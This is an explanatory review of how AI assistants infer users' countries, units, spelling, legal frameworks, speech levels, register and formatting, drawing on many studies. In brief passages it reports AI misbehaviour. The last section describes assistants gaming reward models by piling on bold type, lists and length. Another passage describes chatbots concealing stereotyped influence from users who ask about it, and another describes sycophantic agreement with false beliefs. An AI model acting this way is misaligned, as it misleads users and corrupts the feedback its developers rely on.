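An assistant that has chosen English still has to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, between "colour" and "color", and sometimes between one country's tax law and another's. The right choice usually depends on where the user lives or grew up, and most conversations contain little direct evidence of either.

### Defaults when there is no cue

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for countries' GDP per head, food prices and the distances between cities, without naming a unit. The models gave GDP in US dollars about 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. They gave distances between US cities in miles 73% of the time, but used kilometres for every distance in Germany, Russia, China and Japan. They always gave food prices per pound for the United States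 and per kilogram for countries that use kilograms.

The prompts contained nothing about the person asking, so these defaults depend on the subject of the question. A German planning a drive from New York to Chicago would usually get miles, which may suit someone who will be reading American road signs. But the same default could give the cook an oven temperature in Fahrenheit for any cake the model associates with America.

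The choice of unit also affected whether the number was right. Bui and colleagues scored each model by its average percentage error, counting any error above 100% as 100%:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|answer − truth| / truth, 1))

The default unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. Since a pound is about 0.45 kg, the model evidently had some idea of the prices but failed to convert them. Writing the prompt in the user's language didn't solve the problem. With Korean prompts, the same model scored about 38 points lower for GDP in Korean won than in dollars.

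Large models mostly recovered when they worked in steps, recalling the figure in the default unit and then converting it. This made the replies longer, and a GDP figure in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more to produce than one in dollars. Many newer models reason before answering, so the errors are probably smaller now, but the extra work remains. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found no clear difference in accuracy between mathematics problems with imperial units and the same problems with metric ones. Those problems supply the numbers, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling a fact and converting it.

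AI assistants default to American spelling. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces this default through the stages of building a model, using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of occurrences in six collections of text used for initial training. Across 21 public datasets used for later training, American forms made up 76%, rising to 81% in the data on human preferences and safety.

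The next stage is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.77 tokens for the British spellings and 2.65 for the American ones. To see which form models find more likely, Nayeem and Rafiei also compared sentences that differed only in the regional form. They measured the average cost of predicting each token, where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each one:

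cost = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)

All ten models tested assigned lower probability to the British sentences than to the American ones, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. In all five model families, the gap was larger in the further-trained version than in the base version. This fits the American lean of the later training data, but only a controlled experiment could show that the data caused it.

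The models' own writing also leaned toward American English. When GPT-4o answered encyclopedic questions in about 50 words, 79% of its answers resembled American English more than British. When it was asked to use British English, 45% still did. On more conversational questions, the same request lowered the share from 77% to 35%. For StableLM 2, from a British company, the share on encyclopedic questions fell only from 74% to 70%.

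These percentages come from comparing short phrases with their frequencies in American and British books, so they don't mean that 45% of GPT-4o's "British" answers contained American spellings. An answer of 50 words may contain no word that the two countries spell differently. The measure was right 93% of the time on news articles of known origin. The researchers removed questions that contained any of the regional forms, so the results describe defaults and explicit requests. They don't show whether a model would pick up British spelling from a user who, like the cook, writes "colour" and never mentions spelling.

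### From a cue to a unit

An assistant is rarely certain where a user comes from, but it can still choose a unit sensibly by considering the possibilities together. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, express this as a formula, in which B is a possible background, such as a country:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ over B of P(reply | conversation, B) × P(B | conversation)

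The last factor is the probability that the user has a particular background, given the conversation so far. The factor before it is the probability that a reply, such as one in Celsius, suits a user with that background. Multiplying the two for each background and adding the products gives the overall probability that the reply is suitable.

Suppose 1,000 users ask an assistant about ovens, and 500 are American, 200 are British and 300 come from elsewhere. These numbers are invented. A user who writes "colour" gives the assistant a cue about where they are from.

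| | American | British | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Want °C | 50 | 190 | 285 | 525 |
| Write "colour" | 10 | 180 | 180 | 370 |
| Write "colour" and want °C | 1 | 171 | 171 | 343 |

Before the cue, the probability that a user wants Celsius is 525/1,000, or 52.5%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. After it, the probabilities of the three backgrounds are 2.7%, 48.6% and 48.6%, and the formula gives:

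P(°C) = 0.027 × 0.10 + 0.486 × 0.95 + 0.486 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

The assistant still doesn't know whether the user is British, but this hardly matters for the oven temperature, because both likely groups mostly want Celsius. It should therefore always use Celsius. If it instead chose units in proportion to their probabilities, about one in fourteen users who wrote "colour" would get Fahrenheit for no good reason.

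The conversation also appears in the first factor, so it can settle the unit without revealing anything about the user's background. The cook's remark about 180 °C is enough to settle on Celsius, whether she is Polish, British or an American with a European oven.

### Recognising the country without using it

Miao and colleagues used CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations, to test whether models reason in this way. Each conversation is about a picture and ends in a question such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The picture lets the researchers ask about a quantity without naming a unit. The imagined users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States.

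The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 516 templates, each with gaps for two cues, and then filled the gaps with details from each country. A French user might mention the retailer Fnac, give a phone number in the form 06 12 34 56 78 or have the name Antoine. Every conversation exists in six versions, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the final question |
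| Neutral | A conversation with neutral details in the gaps |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, then the question |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question |
| Full | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

In 3,672 of the conversations, the question is about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and the right unit depends on the user's country. In separate tasks, each model named the user's country and answered the question with a value and a unit. The researchers marked only the unit, so a wrong value, such as one from a misread thermometer, didn't count against the model. For the question task, they told the model to suit the user's preferences and cultural background, but didn't tell it to work out the country first.

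With neutral details, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the right units 30–60% of the time with neutral details, since a model can often guess a common unit, but this accuracy rose much more slowly and still lagged with both cues. When the user stated the country, the gap between knowing the country and choosing its units narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 11B, which seemed unable to connect the two.

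The cues were clear enough for people. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous fifteen years answered as the chatbot and chose a suitable unit 91.2% of the time. They did so only 75% of the time on American conversations mixed in as a check, so people who have been answering for one country can also miss a change of country.

Reasoning closed most of the gap. Models that could reason before answering did better even without special instructions, and they improved much more when prompted to infer the user's background first and then choose an answer to match. The best model in each family then chose units about as accurately as it named countries, or more so. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models kept a larger gap even then. Developers can use this approach by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt and allowing some extra processing, although this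 may not be enough for a small model.

When asked for the user's country without any history, the models most often declined to guess. When they did name a country, it was usually the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B named it 94% of the time. Yet they overwhelmingly used metric units, which an American would not want. A model that chose its units by the formula could not guess the United States and still use metric. More likely, the models chose units by default and inferred the country only when asked.

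Price was the exception because the default was dollars, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used every time. Miao and colleagues searched a large body of web text and found 113 million occurrences of "USD", compared with 58 million for all the other currencies in the study combined. But frequency can't explain every default, since about 70% of speeds in that text were in imperial units and the models still used metric more often.

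The researchers also tried a small sample of price questions in Korean, French and Portuguese. The language made the country very easy to guess, but Qwen3-VL-32B still gave prices in dollars 29% of the time when given only the question and 5% of the time when given both cues.

Another experiment found a much stronger response to a single cue. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between an American and a local answer, such as the more likely of two names. Models did far better with a statement like "I live in Turkey" than when the language of the question was the only hint, usually by more than 10 percentage points and in one case by 68. Adding one local word, such as a dish or a city, sharply reduced this gap. The results may differ from CAPRI's because a Turkish dish is directly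 associated with Turkish names, while getting from Fnac to Celsius requires first connecting Fnac to France.

CAPRI also treats a user's name, postal code or mains voltage as pointing to one country with one correct unit. A name is weaker evidence than the other two, since a user called Antoine may live in Montreal. Some of the answers the benchmark counts as failures could therefore reflect reasonable doubt, but that can't explain the errors that remained after the user had named the country.

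The remaining 1,320 conversations have no correct answer. They involve judgments that differ between countries, such as whether a scene shows afternoon or evening, or whether a quantity is "few" or "some". Adding both cues to a neutral conversation changed the answers of the three largest models 5.6–8.5% of the time on average. The samples for individual countries were too small to show reliably which culture each model's habits most resembled.

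### Rules that differ by country

A user can spot a wrong unit, but may not notice that an answer about tax or employment describes another country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* cites a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI advice applying US tax rules to Canadian clients.

To measure such assumptions, the researchers gave seven models, four American and three Chinese, 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country's rules each one assumed. A second annotator labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

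With no system prompt, about 24% of replies to English prompts assumed US rules, and about 51% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Most of the other replies compared several countries or stayed general. An instruction to be concise made little difference to how often models committed to one country. An instruction to give a single answer tripled the US share for English prompts, to 74.5%, but barely changed China's share for Chinese prompts, which was 53.3%.

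When the language changed, all seven models shifted in the same direction, wherever their developers were based. The prompts were bare noun phrases, and real users tend to give more context, so these rates may differ in ordinary conversations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the training data from that of any hidden instructions the companies add.

Language is weak evidence of a user's country because most widely used languages are spoken in many countries, and because people move. A Chinese-speaking nurse in Toronto may ask about parental leave in Chinese because it is easier for her, but she needs Ontario's rules. In terms of the formula, her language raises the probability that she comes from China, while the right reply depends on where she works. Even people who have never moved may share a language with people who live under different laws. French is an official language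 in 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, *Location Not Found*, 2026). A Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number needs 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain.

Mor-Lan and colleagues put 44 questions of this kind to 32 models in 12 languages. For every language except English, they measured the excess of American answers:

US bias = share of replies containing the US answer − share expected from the correct local answers

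The bias score subtracts the expected rate of US answers because the correct answer for another country sometimes matches the US one. For example, a reply that gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesia is correct, even though it is also the US answer. On average, 50% of replies contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24.

The errors in that figure vary in seriousness. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer but added the American one. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date for the US Constitution. A French reader can ignore an extra American answer, but an American answer alone may mislead them.

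Training models to follow instructions increased the American bias. The researchers think this is because such models list several countries' answers to be helpful, and usually add the United States. The same training made the models somewhat fairer among countries that share a language, because a longer list leaves fewer countries out. Countries with larger populations still had an advantage. Mexico and Spain appeared more often than their share, and Honduras and Bolivia less often.

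The problem also occurs with real users' questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from chatbot logs and a survey, and gave a selection to three widely used models. A default American perspective was among the four most frequent failures. An assistant can reduce the harm by opening with the country it has assumed, as in "In England, you can usually…", and by asking for the country first when a mistake would be serious.

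### Dates, decimals and mixed locales

Mistakes with some local conventions are dangerous because the result still looks correct. In an English text, 123.456 is a little over 123, but in a German one it is over 123 thousand. The date 3/7 is 3 July in Britain and 7 March in the United States.

Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small models on translating sentences containing dates, times and numbers between English and German. A model earned one point for the right value and another for the right local format. The average score was 50.3% when the prompt simply asked for a translation and 49.8% when it named the locales as British English and German. Adding the formatting rules, such as which sign marks the decimal, raised the average only to about 53–54%. Asking for an explanation of the process lowered it to about 40%.

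Scores varied widely by format and direction. Qwen3-4B, the best model, scored 92.2% for numbers going from English into German, but only 64.1% for dates going the other way. Naming the locale raised that date score to 74.9% but cut its score for times from 74.7% to 37.7%. All five models are small enough to run on an ordinary desktop, so the results don't describe the leading assistants. They suggest that a developer who adds a locale code to a prompt should check each format separately. The marking accepted both British and American date orders as English, so it could not detect the confusion over 3/7.

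Models' training data probably contains far more numbers in the American style than in any other. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that style often in large training datasets, but found apostrophes between thousands and digits grouped in pairs much less often.

When a user pastes in a document with ambiguous dates, the rest of the document often shows whether the day or the month comes first. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes an older program that used rules to work this out. It first checked whether one of the numbers was too large to be a month. If that didn't help, as with 01/02/03, it looked for clearer dates in the same text. If it found 12/31/03, which puts the month first, it read 01/02/03 as 2 January. If it found no clearer dates, it treated the first number as the day.

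An assistant can use the same method, as long as it keeps the document's conventions apart from the user's. If the cook pastes in an American page that says "posted 03/07", the assistant should read the date as 7 March and write "7 March" in its reply, because spelling out the month removes the ambiguity.

Units may not be consistent within one country. British drivers use miles per hour and British road signs give distances in miles, but weather forecasts are in Celsius and people often give shorter lengths in metres. Miao and colleagues could not name one correct unit for British users in the CAPRI questions on distance and room size, so they left those users out of them. Countries that look fully metric have exceptions too. Some Japanese annotators gave the size of a room in *jō*, a traditional unit based on tatami mats, and some Korean annotators used *pyeong*. The researchers found neither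 unit in the models' replies.

An assistant should infer the unit for each kind of quantity separately. A British user who gives a room's width in metres probably wants a table's dimensions in metric too, but may still want the distance of a drive to Leeds in miles.

### Whether to adapt to an inferred background

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines *implicit personalization* as inferring a user's background from the way a question is written and tailoring the answer to it. In the paper's example, a model asked "What color is a football?" should answer brown, but if the user spells it "colour", the model should answer black and white.

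They define the effect by comparing replies to users with different backgrounds. If Y is the reply, and b₀ and b₁ are two backgrounds, a model personalizes implicitly when:

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

"Do" means deliberately setting the background while keeping everything else the same, including the meaning of the question. Researchers can't directly set what a model infers about a user, so Jin and colleagues wrote each question twice, once with American words and spellings and once with British ones. Across 1,650 questions, all seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions.

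The result shows that spelling changes the replies, but it does not show that the changed replies suited users better. Half of the questions concerned opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and it is hard to see why the answers to those should depend on a user's spelling.

The researchers propose judging each use of implicit personalization from three ethical perspectives. The first is its consequences, including who benefits and over what period. The second is whether using a user's background breaks a law, for instance on privacy or discrimination. The third is whether people would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented.

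By these tests, the football answer is harmless and useful. Writing worse essays for students who use African American English or are learning English would clearly be wrong. Jin and colleagues report such a disparity only in Alpaca, an early open model, although their results for several others, including GPT-4, also meet their stated threshold for significance. They regard a third case as mixed. When a user first stated a false belief, GPT-4's accuracy on a different question fell by about 7 percentage points. Agreeing with such users may please them, but it spreads misinformation.

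The best argument for adapting is that an assistant can't avoid choosing. A temperature needs a unit, and a model that doesn't infer the user's conventions will use its defaults, which for spelling and money are usually American. Giving both units works for one oven temperature but would clutter a recipe with fifteen ingredients. People adapt this way all the time, and a British baker who gave a Polish customer a temperature in Fahrenheit would seem careless.

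The main risk is stereotyping. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or revealed it indirectly. The replies also hid this influence when users asked about it, so a user could not tell that someone else would have received different suggestions. Accurate averages can also hide stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a demographic profile brought five of seven models' answers closer to people's actual values on average, but it did so by making individuals in the same group look more alike.

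Adapting to a user can also leave out things the user would have wanted. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to a user's profile or past conversations left out more of the useful options. Veselovsky and colleagues found that when they told models where the user lived, the stories the models wrote became more alike and more stereotyped. They reduced this effect by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, so it may be possible to make replies more local without stating the user's background in the prompt.

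Removing all personalization would also have drawbacks. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child, whom age-appropriate recommendations may protect. How users respond to inferred personalization is largely unknown. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, instructed its models to use only what participants had stated and not to speculate.

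Miao and colleagues chose units for CAPRI partly because they are relatively safe to adapt. Countries standardize them, so there is usually a correct answer, and giving a French user temperatures in Celsius implies nothing about French people. Music recommendations and views on marriage have no such standard, so the model has to rely on what it associates with the group. The reply has to name the unit so that the user can spot a mistake. An American reader may take "Set the oven to 160" as Fahrenheit, and "$40" could mean several currencies.

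The assistant can often avoid the dispute because the user's messages or the setting already supply the convention. On the supermarket's website, it should quote prices in złoty to everyone because the shop charges in złoty.

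## Choosing register and formatting

Register is harder to check than units of measurement. A cook can see at once whether a temperature is in Celsius, but how formal or technical a reply should be is a matter of degree. Many other languages also require a model to choose a form of address, while in English "you" works for a child, a customer or a judge.

### Languages that force a choice

French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous*, and Polish speakers between *ty* and *pani*. A careful writer can sometimes avoid the choice by not using "you". That doesn't work in Japanese or Korean, where verb forms also mark respect or familiarity. Korean has six *speech levels*, which are sets of verb endings that reflect the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) notes that two of them are falling out of use. Jeong, Park and colleagues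 (2026), in *LoCar*, focus on the three most common in modern conversation.

| Level | The verb "do" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* | *hamnida* | First meetings, formal reports, safety alerts |
| *Haeyo* | *haeyo* | Everyday polite speech, and the usual choice for AI assistants |
| *Hae* | *hae* | Close friends and family |

In some languages, the choice of register changes even ordinary words. *LoraxBench* (2025) gives the example of Javanese, in which "me" is *kula* in the formal register and *aku* in the casual one. A speaker who picks the wrong one may seem impolite or awkward.

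Researchers at BMW and KAIST, a Korean university, developed LoCar, a test of assistants for Korean cars. They told 11 models which of the three speech levels to use when answering drivers' questions. A reply failed if even one sentence had an ending from another level.

| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
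| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| HCX-007 | 24% | 22% | 75% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 29% | 7% | 77% |

The last two models come from the Korean companies Naver and Kakao, so training by a Korean developer did not guarantee success. Across all 11 models, Jeong and colleagues report average pass rates of 87% for *hae*, 66% for *hapsyo* and 55% for *haeyo*, although the plain mean of the *haeyo* scores they list is 47%. The models often confused the two polite levels, as did the models that the researchers first tried as judges. The judges' agreement with human annotators rose from 69% to 94% after the researchers added a mechanical check of verb endings.

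The marking is strict, since a model that gets 95% of its sentences right would pass only about 74% of the time on six-sentence replies (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Korean speakers also mix the two polite levels in ordinary conversation, so some of the failures might not bother a driver, though a carmaker that has chosen one level for its brand would probably mind more.

All the models could identify the right speech level, so the errors came from producing it. In the OLA experiments on mixed-language messages, telling a model which language to reply in brought its score close to 100%. Speech levels are evidently harder, perhaps because the model has to get the ending right in every sentence, and a very similar ending is always available.

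Inferring the level of formality adds a second source of error. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems that translate English into Japanese often produce language that is too casual, or misuse honorific forms, unless someone specifies the formality. The English text seldom contains enough evidence to determine the right level. An assistant can instead offer both a formal and an informal version. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that Mistral Large translated a message ending "well done, you!" into Russian twice, once with the familiar *ty* and once with the polite *vy*. But both versions used the masculine form of "glad", which implies that the writer is a man, and the output did not mention this choice.

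### Inferring a register from the situation

Apart from forms of address, register consists of many small choices. People use more nouns and fewer contractions in a news report than in conversation, and readers notice when the mixture is wrong, even if they can't say why. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could produce the right mixture from a description of the situation. The five registers they used were conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, short stories and news. For a story, the prompt described a creative-writing forum and gave the topic that a human writer had responded to, but none of that writer's text.

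The researchers counted 67 features in each text, such as pronouns, passives and past-tense verbs. They then measured the distance between the human texts and a model's texts:

distance² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

Here k is a similarity score for two texts, equal to 1 when their features match exactly and close to 0 when they are very different. If a model wrote as people do, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. Two samples of human writing also differ a little by chance, so the researchers repeatedly compared random human samples to find the normal range of distances.

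All seven open models tested fell outside that range, even when the prompt included examples of the register. Which model came closest to human writing depended on the register, and larger models weren't always closer.

Other studies suggest that models trained to follow instructions err towards formal, noun-heavy prose. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which such models used present participial clauses ("leaving the top pale") two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT changed its style between an encyclopedia entry and a college essay, but less than people do.

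Replies are also this formal when nothing in the prompt calls for it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), replies written with a neutral context were about as formal as those for news or school, and contained more hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems" than either. Someone who gives no cues therefore gets a register that belongs to particular situations, just as someone who doesn't specify a unit may get an answer in miles.

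Later stages of training are a likely reason that AI assistants sometimes fail to match the style of a genre. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 leading models with human writing in English and Czech. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models, which had only learned to predict text, generally matched each genre's style better than the versions trained to follow instructions. The models also did better in English than in Czech.

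#### Adapting to a particular reader

A model may also have cues about the reader's background. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) found that models changed their courtesies and vocabulary depending on the role of the person asking a library for help. They tended to greet graduate students with "dear" and to close messages to faculty and outside users with "regards". A role is only moderate evidence of how technical a reply should be, since a professor of history may be new to chemistry databases. The terms people use in their questions are usually better evidence.

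*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt their style to different social groups. The researchers collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities concerned with poverty and saving money, and from others devoted to pursuits such as golf and sailing. They had four models, including GPT-5, continue each text from its first 25 words, then compared each continuation with the original on 94 measures of style.

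The models adapted only slightly. When the prompt named the writer's social class, they exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the poorer group used and longer words than the richer group used. GPT-5 and Gemma also wrote about twice as much as the human writers, whatever the prompt. Continuing someone's post is a different task from replying to that person, but the result suggests a risk in describing the user in the system prompt. The model may caricature the user's group, when it could learn how that person writes from their own messages.

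### Moving towards the other person's style

People tend to adopt some of the words, sentence patterns and message lengths of whoever they are talking to. Linguists call this *accommodation*, or *convergence* when the two styles become more alike. Priming partly explains it, because a word someone has just heard comes to mind more easily. But *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews evidence that people also adjust to the particular partner, for example according to whether they believe that person is a native speaker. The conceptual pacts that Brennan and Clark found, in which pairs kept saying "loafer", are a related habit.

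Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. These came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for learners of English. Because the original speaker's line was available for each turn, the researchers could check whether a model converged more than a person had in the same place. For length, they used this score, in which a and b are the lengths of the reply and of the message before it:

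similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A nine-word answer to the cook's three-word question would score 0.5, and a 200-word answer 0.03. A three-word answer would score a perfect 1 even if it were too short to help her, so a higher score isn't always better.

In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model matched the length of the previous message significantly more closely than the human speaker had. In 38, it reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words. Models trained to follow instructions generally matched the previous speaker less than base models did, which often made them more like human speakers, but they repeated names more than people did.

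Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, then examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The measure was how much more often a reply contains a feature when the message before it does:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 30% of all replies contain a negative word such as "not", but 50% of replies to messages that contain one do, the convergence is 0.20. The English results covered function words, such as pronouns and articles, and the 100 most common suitable nouns.

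| Who converges | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it, and about three times as much for nouns. It also converged more than its users in the other seven languages. Convergence did not consistently rise or fall during a conversation.

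The noun figure probably overstates the copying of style. Any competent writer asked for a story about a dog will use the word "dog", and chatbot users make many such requests. Function words depend less on the topic, so they are better evidence, and the gap for them is much smaller. The conversations also involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

Together with the work on register, these results suggest that models pick up a user's words more readily than the user's style. A reply that keeps the cook's word "twaróg" but otherwise reads like a textbook still doesn't match her informal tone.

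### When copying is a mistake

Some matching seems to help. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites a study in which clients had less distress after treatment when their therapist's language style was closer to their own. This is a correlation, and clients who are easier to treat may also be easier to match. In another cited study, even slight emotional matching by a chatbot made people rate it as more competent, trustworthy and supportive. The review also notes that therapists often slowed down when their patients began to speak faster. They were responding to the patient's state, and copying it would probably have made things worse.

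The same applies to an angry user. Someone who types "WHY does this keep failing" wants a quick and direct solution, so the assistant should drop the pleasantries but not reply in capitals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in English, Chinese and Japanese in which impolite prompts tended to lower the quality of models' work. A frustrated user might therefore get a worse answer when they most need a good one. In the same tests, exaggerated politeness did not reliably help, and the best level of politeness differed between languages.

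Typing errors are accidental. A cook who writes "tempreture" doesn't expect to see that spelling in the reply, but if she writes "colour", she is following a convention that she would like the assistant to share. Lower-case messages are in between. They suggest that she is relaxed about style, but hardly anyone would be annoyed to get capital letters back.

Dialect is also a convention, but matching it takes more care because it often belongs to a community that the assistant is not part of, and an imitation can sound like mockery. Models may also attach stereotypes to dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B associated dialect speakers with words such as "tourism", "community" and "informal", and speakers of standard German with words such as "publishing", "technical" and "academia". An assistant should understand a message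 in Bavarian dialect without thinking less of the writer. Relaxed standard German is the safer reply unless the user asks for dialect.

Forms of address show most clearly why an assistant can't copy the user's register as a general rule. A Korean driver may speak to the car in *hae*, the speech level people use with a friend or someone much younger. If the assistant answered in *hae*, it would be claiming the same familiarity, and many drivers would find that rude. The driver's choice is evidence about the relationship, but the assistant still has to work out which level it should use. With no other cue, *haeyo* is a reasonable default because it is polite without being stiff.

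A useful test for copying a feature of a user's writing is whether the user would want it in text written for them. By this test, an assistant should copy British spelling, brevity and the word "twaróg", but not misspellings or rage.

### Cues to layout

Layout depends first on where the text will appear. A chat window usually turns Markdown into headings and bold type. Many terminals and plain-text emails show the raw symbols, so a bold warning appears with two asterisks on each side. In speech, a table is useless and a list of nine items is hard to remember.

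OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec explains that an assistant built into another product cannot know how its messages relate to what the end user sees. Some developers pass the output to a program that needs an exact format, and there may be no reader at all. The developer can tell the assistant where its replies go with one sentence in the system prompt, such as "a speech system will read your replies aloud". Without that sentence, the assistant has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a request for a shell command or a transcript with no punctuation. Plain paragraphs are then the safest choice, because they look acceptable almost anywhere.

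Length matters more when the reply is spoken, since a listener can't skim. LoCar rated replies for brevity and clarity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the 11 models averaged between 2.19 and 2.92. But the human annotators agreed much less about conciseness (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the three speech levels (0.65 to 0.95). Conciseness is harder to agree on than a verb ending, which is right or wrong, because people differ over how much detail a driver needs.

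The next cue is the type of text requested. A recipe has numbered steps, a letter of condolence has none, and a shell script needs comments in its own syntax. These conventions come from the type of text, so they should usually override the user's own writing habits. A user who has sent only one-line messages and then asks for a wedding speech still wants a full speech.

For ordinary answers, the user's own messages are better evidence. A three-word question suggests that a short answer will do, but length is a weaker cue than it seems, since a short question such as "is this contract safe to sign?" may need a long answer. A message with headings and numbered points suggests that the user is comfortable with structure and may want each point answered in turn. Pasted text shouldn't count here either, so the headings in the cook's American recipe are no reason to put headings in the reply.

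### Where the lists, bold type and long replies come from

Many assistants use headings, bold type and bullet points even where the cues are against them. Part of the reason is the way developers train them. After the first stage of training, people or other models compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Developers often use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply a score, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. The usual formula for the probability that reply A beats reply B is:

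P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two equally good replies should have equal scores, which gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If bold type alone adds one point to a reply's score, that reply's probability rises to 73%. The assistant can then raise its scores by adding bold type to everything, which is easier than improving the content.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested for formatting biases using pairs of replies that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo, which many researchers were using to judge replies, preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. People favored the same features, but usually less strongly. In a large collection of votes by chatbot users, the winning replies averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160.

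The researchers also measured how little biased data it takes to create a formatting preference. They started with about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every example containing lists. A reward model trained on these preferred a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of examples favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

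Llama 3 8B already used a lot of lists and bold type, and it used more of both after further training with these reward models. This happened even with the reward model whose data contained no examples of either, so filtering the data was not enough to prevent it.

Some of the preference for lists comes from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the content as similar as possible. The models they tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges only about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on unnecessary jargon.

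The data behind those reward models shows a milder preference. When only one reply had a list, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The comparison with 89.5% is rough because the replies were different, but it suggests that training can turn a moderate human preference into a nearly automatic one.

The test questions for lists were single sentences sent to a public chatbot site, and a list may well be a good answer to many of them. But a reward model can learn from such cases that lists are good and apply that to every case. The 34.5% of choices that went against lists may include situations where a list was out of place. Training on the resulting scores gives an assistant an incentive to ignore cues such as the cook's three-word question, and the habit can persist even when the assistant has a record that a user prefers short replies.

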